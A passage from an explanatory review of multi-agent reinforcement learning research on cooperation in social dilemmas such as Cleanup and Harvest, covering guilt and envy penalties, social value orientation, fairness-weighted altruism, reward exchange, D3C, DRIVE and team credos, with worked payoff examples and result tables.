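| Agents have the envy penalty | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent with the guilt penalty can lower it by cleaning the river, because this gives the other agents more apples to collect. Agents learn this quickly by trial and error. In groups where all five agents had the penalty, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. The agents did not need to fine each other, since the penalty acted directly on those that were getting ahead.

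Guilt helped less in Harvest, where the cooperative act is to leave an apple alone. The size of the guilt penalty depends on who is near which apples at that moment, so it is a poor guide to which apples to spare.

The guilt and envy penalties also depend on timing. Over-harvesting brings apples now and scarcity much later, and learning agents have trouble connecting the two. The penalties apply as soon as one agent pulls ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared, and the envy penalty in Harvest also had to coincide with the over-harvesting to help. This suggests that the penalties work partly by giving agents early warning of a loss they would all suffer later.

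### How fines protected the apples

Envy gives agents that fall behind a reason to fine those ahead, but it doesn't directly stop an agent from over-harvesting. For example, an agent that has recently earned 4 has a reason to fine a rival that has earned 10, if it can.

| | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Selfish reward | Reward with envy (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 4 | 10 | 4 | −26 |
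| Fine | 3 | −40 | 3 | 3 |

A selfish agent loses 1 by firing. The envious agent raises its reward from −26 to 3 by firing, and any α above 1/6 would make the fine worthwhile in this example. The rival, which may be entirely selfish, learns that taking apples too fast is followed by a loss of 50, so the fine sustains cooperation here even though it is an act of aggression.

Under this formula, an agent envies anyone who has earned more, whether by over-harvesting or by careful picking. Hughes and colleagues suggest some reasons why greedy agents might still receive most of the fines in Harvest. Avoiding a punisher may itself mean leaving apples alone, and punishers have reason not to fire at one another because the target might retaliate. In Cleanup, fining an agent in the orchard doesn't make cleaning the river any more attractive, which would explain why envy failed there.

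The method was also very wasteful. Each hit destroyed payoffs worth 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues report that groups in Harvest lost huge amounts to fines. These groups still earned much more than selfish groups, whose apples ran out.

Envy can also lead agents to do harm where there is nothing to protect. In a simpler game, two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent can press a button that removes all the apples its neighbour has yet to collect, but gains nothing by pressing it. Envious agents pressed the button and selfish agents did not. In a companion game, the agent with all the apples could send the rest of its supply to the other room. Agents with the guilt penalty did so significantly more often than selfish agents, although it could only lower their own payoffs.

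### Social value orientation

Guilt and envy compare an agent's payoff with others' and penalise any gap. Psychologists also describe people by the split they prefer between themselves and others, a trait called social value orientation. McKee and colleagues turned it into a training reward. They start with the angle that describes the payoffs an agent observes:

observed angle = arctan(average payoff of the others / own payoff)

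If an agent earns 3 and the others average 1, the angle is about 18°. If everyone earns the same, it is 45°, and if only the others earn anything, it is 90°. Each agent also has a target angle, and its reward is:

reward = own payoff − k × |target angle − observed angle|

The constant k sets how much the target matters. An agent with a target of 0° prefers to be the only one earning, one at 45° prefers equal payoffs, and one at 90° prefers that everything go to the others, though its own payoff still counts in its reward. The angle measures only the ratio between the agent's payoff and the others', so an agent at 45° has no penalty whether everyone collects one apple or ten.

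McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples that never grow back once they are picked bare. The table shows the group's total payoff and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

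| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A preference for equal payoffs did little to raise the total payoff. In HarvestPatch, this is probably because selfish agents already earned similar amounts while they stripped the patches, so the penalty for inequality had little to correct.

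Populations of uniform altruists earned a lot in total, but most of it went to a few agents. Every agent preferred that the others have the apples, but someone had to eat them, so most agents settled into serving the group while a few specialised in collecting what the others left or produced. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median payoffs, which were higher in mixed populations in both HarvestPatch (27.8 against 15.8) and Cleanup (14.4 against 4.2).

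They attribute the better results to diversity, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations' success there could come from the average target as much as from the variation around it. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations did only slightly better. Among the mixed populations with a high average target, more variation went with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch, but they found no such effect in Cleanup. However, they had chosen k to suit uniform altruists, which makes the mixed populations' lead in Cleanup more impressive.

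The link between an agent's target and its behaviour is clearer. In one mixed population per game, each with an average target of 75°, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, so fewer agents picked from the same patch. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and left for the river while apples were still in view. Overall, agents behaved a little more selfishly than their targets implied.

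Later work dropped the target. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use this reward for an agent with angle θ:

reward = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × average payoff of the others

Dividing by cos θ gives the familiar weight formula, with a weight of tan θ on the others' average. An angle of 45° gives a weight of 1, and −15°, which they also used, gives a spiteful weight of about −0.27. Unlike the target-angle version, this one rewards an agent at 45° for a larger total, regardless of how the group divides it.

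### Adding fairness to altruism

The uniform altruists' unequal payoffs point to a weakness of any plain weighted sum, which can be high even if one agent gets nothing. Two papers that appeared online in 2026 change the sum so that it falls when payoffs are unequal.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which carries the date of a 2022 conference, combine two agents' payoffs like this:

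reward = (s × own payoff^ρ + (1 − s) × other's payoff^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here, s is the self-interest share. At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ give inequality more weight. The Cleanup experiments used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Suppose two agents can divide 10 apples.

| Own apples | Other's apples | Weighted sum (ρ = 1) | With fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1.7 |
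| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |

Under the weighted sum, the agent prefers to get nothing and let the other take all 10, but adding the fairness term makes it prefer the equal split. A share of 0.3 corresponds to a weight of about 2.3, so without the fairness term this agent would accept losses larger than its partner's gains. Wei and colleagues also apply the formula to expected future payoffs, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared past ones.

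The experiments used two agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with half of all cleaning attempts failing to make Cleanup harder. The baselines were selfish agents, agents with an equal team reward, and agents penalized for inequality.

| Reward | Cleanup, total payoff per step | Cleanup runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest, total payoff per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism plus fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |
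| Equal team reward | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Inequality penalties | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |

In every run with selfish or team rewards, one agent cleaned while the other did almost all the harvesting. The new reward had a smaller advantage when cleaning worked normally. Both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the new reward, compared with 3 of 10 with the inequality penalties.

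In Cleanup, a lower self-interest share led to more cleaning, while a lower ρ divided the work and the apples more evenly without changing total cleaning much. In Harvest, altruism accounted for nearly all of the effect, since payoffs were already close to equal. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so its differences are less certain. In that comparison, agents with inequality penalties did worse than selfish agents, although envy had greatly helped groups of five.

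Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace payoffs with their logarithms:

objective = log(own payoff) + w × Σ log(other's payoff)

In the long game, an agent's payoff is the discounted total it expects. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time a payoff doubles, so an extra apple counts for much more when it goes to an agent that has few. This idea, called proportional fairness, comes from telecommunications, where engineers use it to divide network capacity.

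In a two-agent dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once w reaches log(T/R) / log(R/S), where T is the temptation payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and S the sucker's payoff. All payoffs must be positive, so we add 1 to each payoff in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives T = 5, R = 4, S = 1 and 2 for mutual defection. The threshold is then 0.16, about half the one third required with a plain weight. An agent will cooperate with a defector only if w is at least about 0.76, because cooperating leaves it with the lowest payoff, which the logarithm penalizes heavily. Between the two thresholds, the game has the structure of a Stag Hunt. With a plain weight, both thresholds are one third, so there is no such range.

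Xu and colleagues then trained seven agents in Cleanup, in short episodes of 100 steps. At w = 1, groups with the logarithmic objective collected about 120 apples, compared with about 40 for groups that maximised the plain sum. In the plain-sum groups, only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. They attribute this to the difficulty of assigning credit when agents share a reward.

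They also varied the weight in the logarithmic objective. Results were best at w = 0.7 and worst at w = 1, so a partly shared objective did better than a fully shared one. They ran the plain sum only at w = 1, which limits the comparison because a smaller weight might have improved the plain sum too. They didn't compare their method with guilt or envy, and they acknowledge that apples grew back too fast for seven agents to create real scarcity.

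### What happens when some agents free-ride

Hughes and colleagues found that guilt works only if a large part of the group has it, and they describe agents with the guilt penalty as quite exploitable. Under the formula, a selfish agent incurs no penalty for staying in the orchard, and the agents that clean for it fall behind. An agent's guilt penalty does not depend on those who are ahead of it, so the cleaners no longer have a reason to keep the free-rider supplied.

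Envy in Harvest is the exception. One envious agent among four selfish ones was enough, because fines make over-harvesting less rewarding even for agents with no concern for others. In both altruism-and-fairness papers, every agent in a group had the same formula and coefficients, so neither tested a mixed group. Wei and colleagues note that their agents tend not to punish free-riders. With their settings for Cleanup, an agent whose selfish partner takes all 10 apples still gets a reward of 1.7, compared with 0 if nobody cleans, so it might well go on cleaning. The logarithm in Xu and colleagues' objective should offer more protection, since an agent with almost no apples gains a great deal by collecting some for itself.

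McKee and colleagues' mixed populations don't settle the matter either, because almost none of the agents in the successful ones were close to selfish. The average in those populations was 75°, so an agent below 45° would have been at least two and a half standard deviations below it.

Madhushani and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training a selfish agent against partners with a range of angles. In games built on Chicken and Stag Hunt, the agent learned to adjust its behaviour to its partner. In the game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned a single policy for every partner. That policy was probably defection, which scores higher against any partner that doesn't retaliate.

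Human groups also contain free-riders, but information about who is doing the work helps these groups cooperate. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. When players could tell each other apart and see how much each had recently cleaned, they cleaned more, earned more and took turns at the river. When all the other players looked the same and their contributions were hidden, cooperation broke down. The researchers reproduced this with agents whose penalties were based on comparing cleaning instead of apples. Agents received a large penalty for cleaning less than the group's average and a small one for cleaning more. Again, all the agents had the penalties, and the designers had in effect told them that cleaning mattered.

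Selfish agents also have an advantage if preferences can change. Hughes and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) in which an evolutionary process set the strength of such preferences in Cleanup. Altruistic preferences did not evolve when selection favoured the agents with the highest individual payoffs, but they could evolve when selection tied the fitness of a group's members together.

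## How much reward must be shared before cooperation pays

A self-interested agent has no reason to adopt guilt or altruism if it does better without them, but a contract might give it one. Willis and colleagues propose reward exchange, in which agents commit before a game to keep a share s of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. In their example, villagers all cut wood in one forest. If each has pledged part of their wood to the others, overcutting is less profitable, and a villager who holds back also receives part of the others' larger harvests later.

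Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of reward that agents can keep while cooperation is still dominant. When this level is high, a little sharing is enough to make cooperation dominant.

### Deriving the threshold

Under reward exchange, the two actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far have these effects on an agent's reward:

- Defecting adds 1 to its own payoff. It keeps a share s of this, so it gains s × 1.
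- Cooperating adds 3 to the other agent's payoff. It receives a share 1 − s of this, so it gains (1 − s) × 3.

Cooperating brings more reward when 3(1 − s) > s, or s < 3/4. The other agent's action doesn't affect this comparison, so cooperation is dominant at any share below 3/4. At 3/4 the agents are indifferent. This threshold is equivalent to the weight of one third found earlier, since w = (1 − s)/s.

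The contract doesn't reduce the agents' rewards if both cooperate. Each hands over a quarter of its 3 and receives the same amount back, so both end up with 3 instead of the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

The level is 2/3 for both Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, an agent is tempted to defect when the other cooperates, which raises its own payoff from 3 to 4 and lowers the other's from 3 to 1. In Stag Hunt, an agent is tempted to defect when the other defects, which raises its own payoff from 0 to 1 and also lowers the other's from 3 to 1. In both games, the agent gains 1 by defecting and the other loses 2, so cooperation is dominant when 2(1 − s) > s, or s < 2/3.

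Playing a game a fixed number of times doesn't change how much reward agents must share to make cooperation worthwhile. Agents treat the last round as a single game, so nothing they do in the round before can influence it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Paying only the agents that matter

Willis and colleagues extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to three agents in two ways. In both versions, a defector earns 1. In the symmetrical version, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two agents. In the cyclical version, the agents form a ring and a cooperator gives 3 to the next agent.

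If the agents share equally, each receives (1 − s)/2 of every other agent's payoff. Cooperating adds 3 to the others' payoffs in total, so the cooperator gets back 3(1 − s)/2. This is more than s when s < 3/5, in both versions.

But in the ring, half of the sharing is wasted. Agent 1's payoff depends on whether agent 3 cooperates, not on what agent 2 does, so agent 1 gains nothing by sharing with agent 2. If each agent shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep 3/4 of its payoff, as in the two-agent game. Each column below shows where one agent's payoff then goes.

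| | Payoff of 1 | Payoff of 2 | Payoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Reward of 2 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Reward of 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Agents in the symmetrical version can't share less in this way, because each depends equally on both of the others. The gap widens in larger groups. Agents in a ring can keep 3/4 of their reward regardless of group size, while agents in a symmetrical game of ten can keep only 1/4.

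Willis and colleagues also tried a circle in which every agent affects every other, with the effect halving at each step of distance. As the circle grows, the share of its own reward that each agent can keep levels off at 3/7. Each agent gives 2/7 of its reward to each of its two nearest neighbours and nothing to anyone else. It benefits a little from agents further away, but their own neighbours already give them enough to make them cooperate.

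For games without such a neat structure, a computer can find the best transfers with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to constraints that are all weighted sums. Here the unknowns are the fractions of each agent's payoff that go to each agent. The program maximises the smallest fraction that any agent keeps, under three constraints:

- every fraction lies between 0 and 1
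- the fractions of each agent's payoff add up to 1
- for each agent, and for every combination of the others' actions, cooperating brings at least as much reward as defecting.

In one irregular three-agent game, equal sharing would let the agents keep at most 0.364 of their payoffs, barely more than the third they would keep under an equal team reward. The program found transfers that let each agent keep 0.487 of its payoff.

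The number of possible combinations of actions doubles with each extra agent. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues solved a game with eight agents in 0.02 seconds and one with 17 agents in 86 seconds. Just listing the payoffs of a 30-agent game would take about 30 billion numbers.

The program also does not account for fairness. Suppose agent 1's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are three times as large, so that mutual cooperation gives 9 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. Making cooperation dominant for both leaves each with 6, because agent 1 would be tempted to defect if it kept any more of its own payoff. Agent 1 still gets more than the 3 it would get from mutual defection, but it could fairly object. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the surplus to a third party, the "lawyer", who distributes it only to agents that cooperated. The two agents could then end up with 8 and 4, for example.

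### Comparison with the selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer had already proposed a similar measure, the selfishness level of a game. It is the smallest multiple of social welfare that must be added to every agent's payoff so that a social optimum (an outcome with the highest possible welfare) becomes a Nash equilibrium. If only one outcome is optimal, the level is the largest ratio of an agent's gain from departing from it to the group's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gains 1 while social welfare drops from 6 to 4, so the level is 1/2. That corresponds to w = 1/3, as in the earlier comparison of reward formulas, so the two measures agree here.

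The selfishness level and the self-interest level disagree about Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there, so the selfishness level is 0, but agents must give up a third of their payoffs before cooperation becomes dominant. Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level measures how much concern for others keeps agents at the best outcome once they have reached it. The self-interest level covers agents that expect others to defect. It is the safer guide for learning agents, because selfish pairs often failed to reach the good equilibrium in Peysakhovich and Lerer's Stag Hunts.

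Willis and colleagues describe a game in which the group does best when exactly two of three agents cooperate. They compare it to paying taxes to a government that wastes money if it gets too much. Equal sharing at s = 3/5 makes each of the three best outcomes an equilibrium, but the agents don't know which of them should defect. Unequal transfers can make one of these outcomes dominant, but the agents must agree in advance on which one, and some can then keep only 3/11 of their payoffs.

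Both measures can move in the opposite direction to the price of anarchy. In a public-goods game, agents contribute to a pot, which is multiplied and then split equally among them. Apt and Schäfer's formula implies that agents can keep a share of their own rewards equal to the multiplier divided by the number of agents and still have reason to contribute. With four agents, raising the multiplier from 2 to 3 raises this share from 1/2 to 3/4, so cooperation requires less sharing. It also raises the price of anarchy from 2 to 3, because the group loses more if nobody contributes.

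The effect of group size depends on how the benefits of cooperation spread. In the symmetrical game above, one agent's cooperation produces a total benefit of 3, regardless of group size. In Apt and Schäfer's n-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives every other agent the full benefit. The table gives the thresholds for both games, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

| Agents | Total benefit of 3: share kept | Total benefit of 3: weight w | Benefit of 3 to each other agent: share kept | Benefit of 3 to each other agent: weight w |
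|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

If the total benefit of cooperation is fixed, the weight agents must place on each other agent's payoff stays the same as the group grows, so agents in a large group have to give away nearly all of their reward. If every agent receives the full benefit, the share of reward they must give away stays the same, so the weight on each other agent can be tiny in a large group.

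In some games the selfishness level is infinite, such as a tragedy of the commons in which agents can take any amount from a shared resource. At the best total harvest, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total but still benefits the agent. Only a weight of 1 removes this temptation completely. With a weight just below 1, agents would overharvest slightly, so the result can still be good, though not perfect, when the selfishness level is infinite.

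### Estimating the level from learned behaviour

Cleanup and Harvest have far too many possible policies for this kind of calculation, so in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the games' self-interest levels by training agents. They used versions called Clean Up and Commons Harvest, each with seven agents and episodes of 2,000 steps. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

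The researchers started with one purely selfish agent and added more one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. The researchers explain that an agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the loss when its picking slows regrowth.

They then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in steps, training the agents for 9,000 episodes at each one. Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder, since cooperation has to replace behaviour the agents have already learned. They repeated everything with five random seeds and took the self-interest level to be the largest s at which the group's total payoff was not significantly below the best average.

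| Share kept (s) | Weight on each other agent (w) | Commons Harvest, total payoff | Clean Up, total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

They estimate the level at 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up, so agents had to give away about 70% or more of their payoffs. However, the weight on each other agent's payoff was only 0.4 to 0.5.

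The jump in Commons Harvest is clear, but the estimate for Clean Up is less certain. The total was lower at 0.29 than at 0.25, with a p-value of 0.06, which is significant only under the study's cutoff of 0.1. With the more usual cutoff of 0.05, the estimate would be the same as for Commons Harvest. Agents had also trained for longer by the time they reached the lower shares, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement.

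Reward exchange changed how agents divided the work in Clean Up. In one selfish group, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left for the orchard when apples appeared and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full-time. It picked no apples and received all its reward from the others' harvests.

### Schelling diagrams

To check that these games were dilemmas, Willis and colleagues compared cooperators' and defectors' payoffs, as Hughes and colleagues had done for Cleanup and Harvest. They plotted the two payoffs as lines against the number of other agents cooperating, in a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. These are the numbers for the symmetrical three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma.

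| Other agents cooperating | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Payoff from defecting | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Reward from either action at s = 3/5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The line for defecting is always 1 higher, so defection is dominant. Both lines rise because everyone benefits when others cooperate. Mutual cooperation (3) is better than mutual defection (1). Reward exchange at s = 3/5 brings the two lines together.

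For the learned games, the researchers took cooperative policies from groups trained with reward exchange and defecting policies from selfish groups, then mixed the two in every proportion. In Commons Harvest, an agent always got more reward by defecting, but each additional cooperator raised the group's total reward. Clean Up was also a dilemma, and its total reward jumped when a second agent cooperated, because a single agent can't remove waste as fast as it builds up.

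A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. Five agents choose among red mushrooms, which give the eater a reward of 1, green ones, which give 2 split among everyone, and blue ones, which give 3 split among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward, even though the rules seem to favor selfishness. In the Schelling diagram, agents generally did better by cooperating, and the total was highest with one defector.

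Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms gets less reward at first but gains later, when others eat the new ones. Selfish agents that began training in a full group missed this delayed benefit and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that started alone and gained companions gradually learned to eat green ones, because each agent gets more reward from a green mushroom when the group is small. So the poor results came from a failure to learn, and the agents' interests hardly conflicted.

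### Why partial sharing beat a team reward

Willis and colleagues also trained new groups of seven agents that had previously played only alone. Selfish groups failed to cooperate. Groups with an equal team reward did cooperate, but groups trained at the self-interest level had the highest total payoff in both games.

The researchers suggest that an agent learns more easily when its own actions have a larger effect on its reward. With a team reward, an apple is worth 1/7 to each of the seven agents, whoever picks it. With a share of 0.29, it is worth 0.29 to the agent that picks it and about 0.12 to each of the others. The agent can then more easily link its reward to its own picking, while the others' rewards still count enough to discourage overharvesting. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but it fits Xu and colleagues' result in Cleanup, where a weight of 0.7 worked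 better than 1.

Groups whose agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the self-interest level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. Agents that have not yet learned to defect may therefore need less sharing than the estimates suggest. Willis and colleagues still recommend training at the self-interest level, because agents that keep more could get stuck in selfish behaviour.

### Letting agents adjust their own weights

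With reward exchange, someone must work out beforehand how much reward agents should share. In the D3C method of Gemp and colleagues, agents work this out themselves during training. Each starts by keeping 99% of its own payoff and dividing the remaining 1% among the others, then adjusts these fractions.

The aim is to lower the price of anarchy, but calculating it would mean finding the game's worst equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that covers only the next small step of learning. For agents that minimise a loss, such as travel time, each agent's estimate is roughly:

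1 + step size × max(0, growth rate of the agent's loss after sharing)

While an agent's loss is falling, its estimate is 1, the lowest possible value, and the agent doesn't change its fractions. If the loss grows, the agent changes them. Gemp and colleagues compare this to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent repeats an action that went well and switches after one that went badly.

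In reinforcement learning, an agent makes a small random change to its fractions and keeps it for a random number of training steps. If its results get worse, it moves its fractions in the opposite direction. The agent doesn't need access to the other agents' policies, but every agent must broadcast its payoffs.

Agents using D3C came close to the best possible result in several games. In a traffic network, four drivers each needed 65 minutes until a new shortcut opened. All four took it, and the time rose to 80 minutes. D3C brought the average back to nearly 65. In another game, a predator chases two agents around a table, and its target can escape only if the other agent moves out of the way, which slightly reduces that agent's reward. The agents learned to give weight to each other's rewards and approached the highest possible total.

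The weights didn't always settle. In Coins, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is that other agent's colour. Agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, defected for a while, then cooperated again. Their weights shifted towards self-interest while they were defecting. In Cleanup, D3C agents took turns cleaning and harvesting, and all earned something. Agents trained on the group's total payoff always split into three harvesters and two cleaners, and the cleaners earned nothing.

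In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemp and colleagues also had agents adjust their fractions using only their original losses. This worked with two agents but failed with three, five and ten.

D3C doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate or want to take part. Gemp and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as proof that no mechanism can guarantee an efficient outcome, a balanced budget, willing participants and equilibrium behaviour all at once. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget, so the agents' rewards always add up to the total the game gives out. Willis and colleagues note that D3C fell short of the best cooperative totals in the learned games, and that it balances lower losses against less sharing instead of searching for the smallest share that guarantees cooperation.

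### Incentives when payoffs change

Incentives that work at the start of training can fail if payoffs later change in size. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that reward or penalise one another as they play. In MATE, an earlier method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If every payoff becomes ten times as large, the token must be worth at least 10, although the dilemma is the same. Sharing a fixed fraction of reward avoids this problem because the gains from cooperating and defecting grow by the same factor.

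Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, uses the differences between agents' payoffs:

1. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its payoff to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own average payoff and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

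Suppose one agent keeps defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The defector reports its reward of 4, and the cooperator, whose average reward is 0, replies with the difference, −4. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 4, so they swap payoffs. If both agents make the same choice, the difference is 0 and their rewards don't change. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, because it earns 3 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 4 rather than 1 against a defector.

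Altmann and colleagues compared the methods in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with 12 agents, running each 20 times. With stable payoffs, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in Coins and Harvest. The researchers then made payoffs rise steadily, shrink, jump in steps or swing up and down. DRIVE agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when payoffs came close to zero. MATE did much worse in every case but one, and sometimes worse than having no incentives. LIO, in which agents learn how much to pay one another, maintained its performance in four-agent Coins but got worse in the other games.

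Every change in these tests affected all agents' payoffs equally. DRIVE compares one agent's payoff with another's, so it could penalise the wrong agent if only one agent's payoffs grew.

### What the agreements depend on

Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits, so that each would have less reason to overfish and more reason to keep the ocean healthy. Such an agreement needs a common currency, a binding promise and honest reports of payoffs, all of which a simulation provides automatically.

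Agents may be able to share rewards as money, but many payoffs lose value when transferred. If each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma valued what it received at half its value to the giver, cooperating would bring 1.5(1 − s) instead of 3(1 − s), and the largest share that agents could keep and still benefit from cooperating would fall from 3/4 to 3/5.

Agents also have to sign the agreement and keep it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents have reason to sign, because without the agreement they can expect to defect and get 1 each. In Chicken, an agent that expects the other to give way can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the agreement, so it may reasonably refuse. Once the game is over, an agent gains by keeping its whole payoff, so a court, a program or the agent's concern for its reputation must enforce the agreement.

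Finally, agents have to report their payoffs honestly. Suppose two agents agree to keep 70% of their payoffs, below the 75% threshold, but one hides its payoff and shares none of it. That agent now earns the full 1 by defecting but only 30% of the other agent's 3, or 0.9, by cooperating, so it defects. If they had agreed to keep 60%, cooperating would earn it 1.2, and even the dishonest agent would cooperate. Sharing more than necessary therefore gives some protection against one dishonest agent. If both hide their payoffs, neither receives a share from the other, and the game is the same as it was without sharing.

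DRIVE has the same weakness, because a defector that doesn't report its payoff of 4 keeps it and the cooperator is left with 0. In the two-agent example given by Altmann and colleagues, reporting only lowers the defector's reward, so the defector does better by staying silent. This contradicts their argument that a silent agent gains no stable advantage because it also gives up any benefit from the exchange. In a larger group, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports. But Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that no incentive scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

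These conditions are easy to meet when one developer trains all the agents. Even then, the threshold depends only on the payoffs of agents in the agreement. Willis and colleagues give the example of colluding firms, whose cooperation benefits them at everyone else's expense.

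## Partly selfish teams

An agent can value its partners' payoffs and ignore everyone else's, as colluding firms do. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) divided populations into teams and varied how much each agent valued its own payoff, its team's and the whole population's. They call these weights the agent's credo. In the game Cleanup, slightly selfish agents earned a third more than agents that shared all payoffs equally.

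### Weights on self, team and population

An agent's credo consists of the weights ψ (self), φ (team) and ω (population), which add up to 1. Its reward is:

reward = ψ × own payoff + φ × team's average payoff + ω × population's average payoff

Both averages include the agent's own payoff, so an agent values itself more than ψ suggests. Suppose each agent in a population of six puts a weight of 0.2 on its own payoff and 0.8 on the population's average payoff. Each other agent's payoff then contributes 0.8/6, or about 0.13, to its reward, while its own payoff contributes 0.2 + 0.13 = 0.33. The ratio of these contributions is the weight w it gives each other agent, which is 0.4.

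Radke and colleagues first worked out when cooperation pays in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, where b is larger than c. (The game used in earlier sections has b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.) All agents have the same credo. Each meets a teammate with probability v, but doesn't know in advance whether its partner is one. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner does, when:

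φ × [v(b + c)/2 − c] + ω × (b − c)/2 ≥ ψ × c

Each term is the effect of cooperating on one part of the reward. Cooperating lowers the self part by c. It raises the population part by half of b − c, because the two players split the benefit and the cost. It raises the team part by the same amount if the partner is a teammate and lowers it by c if not, and the expression in square brackets is the average of these two changes.

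The published condition has v − 2c/(b + c) in the brackets instead. The derivation in the appendix rescales the team term but not the other two, so the published condition is correct for purely team-focused agents but weights the terms incorrectly for mixed credos. The corrected condition agrees with the earlier threshold for two agents. With b = 3, c = 1 and no team weight, cooperation is worthwhile as long as ω is at least ψ. When ω and ψ are both one half, an agent keeps 3/4 of its own payoff.

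The corrected condition still assumes that only the two players share payoffs, but the experiments averaged them over whole teams and populations. If an agent can see which team its partner belongs to, the simpler test is whether w × b is greater than c. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation is worthwhile when w is above 0.2. The table applies this test to 25 agents in teams of five.

| Self, team, population | w on a teammate | w on an outsider | Better action with a teammate | Better action with an outsider |
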